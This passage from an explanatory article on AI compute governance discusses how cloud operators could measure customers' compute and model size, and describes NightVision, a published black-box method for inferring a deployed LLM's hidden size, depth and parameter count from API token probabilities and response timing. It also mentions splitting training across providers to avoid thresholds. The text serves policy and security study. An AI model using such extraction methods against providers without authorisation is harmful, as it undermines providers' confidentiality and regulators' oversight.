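Utilization matters more for larger rentals. Heim and colleagues suggest multiplying measured utilization by peak speed. The result is only an upper limit on actual speed if the utilization figure comes from nvidia-smi, which counts a GPU as fully used while even a tiny kernel is running. For a closer estimate, an operator could instead use the share of time that the GPU's matrix units were active.

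A customer could also divide one training run among several providers so that none of them sees the total computation, so Heim and colleagues recommend also recording the rate of computation. A customer who uses 10,000 GPUs for three days stays far below the threshold at that provider, but the provider can tell from the rate that the customer can train at that scale.

Some other rules would need information about size:

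- **A cap on parameters:** A regulator could not enforce it by measuring computation, as the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters show.
- **A minimum size for a paid service:** A user who pays for a large model needs evidence that the provider hasn't substituted a smaller one.
- **A limit on the scale of deployment:** If the limit is in tokens per second, the operator has to know how many operations each token takes. At the rate of computation in the example, a 7-billion-parameter model could process about 29 million tokens per second, and a 70-billion-parameter model about 2.9 million.
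- **A requirement to run an approved model:** The wrong size would prove a violation, but the right size would not prove compliance, because many models have the same size.

The limit on deployment would require knowing the number of active parameters, while a cap would presumably apply to the total. DeepSeek-V3 has about 37 billion active parameters and 671 billion in total, so a rule that referred only to "model size" could mean either of two numbers that differ by a factor of 18.

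### An outsider with no access to the GPU

Someone without hardware access can also estimate the size of a model that the public can use. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method that uses only the application programming interface (API) through which paying users send prompts to a model. The API has to return the probability of each generated token, and the attacker also measures how long the answers take.

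NightVision first estimates the hidden size, h. At the end of each pass, a transformer computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a single vector of h numbers. In a toy model with h = 2, every score is a fixed mix of the same two numbers, so the scores of two tokens are normally enough to work out all the others. In a real model, about h scores determine the rest. An attacker with a large table of scores, with a row for each prompt and a column for each token, can therefore estimate h by counting the linearly independent columns.

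Filling the table is difficult because the API returns a probability only for the token the model outputs. Ellis and colleagues use prompts that make the next token almost random, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols. In their largest tests, they sent each prompt up to a million times and kept the tokens that appeared for enough of the prompts.

The second step estimates depth from response time. For very long prompts, attention takes up most of the time, and Ellis and colleagues use the approximation

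time ≈ β × L × (prompt length)² × h + α.

They find β and α by timing open models with known dimensions, then solve the equation for the number of layers, L. The third step is to calculate the parameter count by assuming Llama's usual proportions, in which each layer has about 13h² parameters, where h is the hidden size, and each token in the vocabulary adds 2h. For 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, this gives 8.0 billion parameters.

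Errors in the hidden size h partly cancel out in the parameter count. The equation fixes the product of h and the depth L, so if the estimate of h is 20% too high, the estimate of L is about 17% too low. The layers' parameter count is proportional to L × h², so it ends up 20% too high, instead of the 44% it would be if L were correct.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The estimate of hidden size was off by 23% on average and was exact for four models. When the attacker already knew the hidden size, the average errors for depth and parameter count were about 53% on models with at least 3 billion parameters. When all three steps were run together on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for hidden size, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

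NightVision is also expensive, typically using about 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, that would be $400,000, and a provider would probably notice the traffic. An older method needed between a twelfth and a 190th as many tokens, but it relied on an API option for adjusting the scores of chosen tokens, which major providers have since removed or restricted. NightVision uses almost all of its tokens to estimate the hidden size. The timing step uses only 10 million, or $10 at the same price.

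In NightVision, the attacker chooses the prompts and so knows how many tokens the model is reading, which an operator who only watches a GPU usually doesn't know. The operator does know the type and number of GPUs, and may be able to see when other requests are running. The attacker has to assume that the service runs much like the reference models. Ellis and colleagues controlled the machines in their tests and have not tried the timing step on varied serving systems.

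An operator could combine both positions if the customer's model has a public API. It could send a 10,000-token prompt at a quiet moment and measure how long the GPU stays busy. Excluding attention scores, a model with 6.4 billion parameters needs about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations to read that prompt, which takes a third of a second on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. A model twice as large would take twice as long. The result would depend on how efficiently the software runs, and for a mixture of experts it would reflect only the active parameters. Nobody has tested this combination, and it would require deliberately experimenting on a customer rather than using routine records. It would not work for a training run or a model the customer uses only internally, because neither has an API open to the operator.
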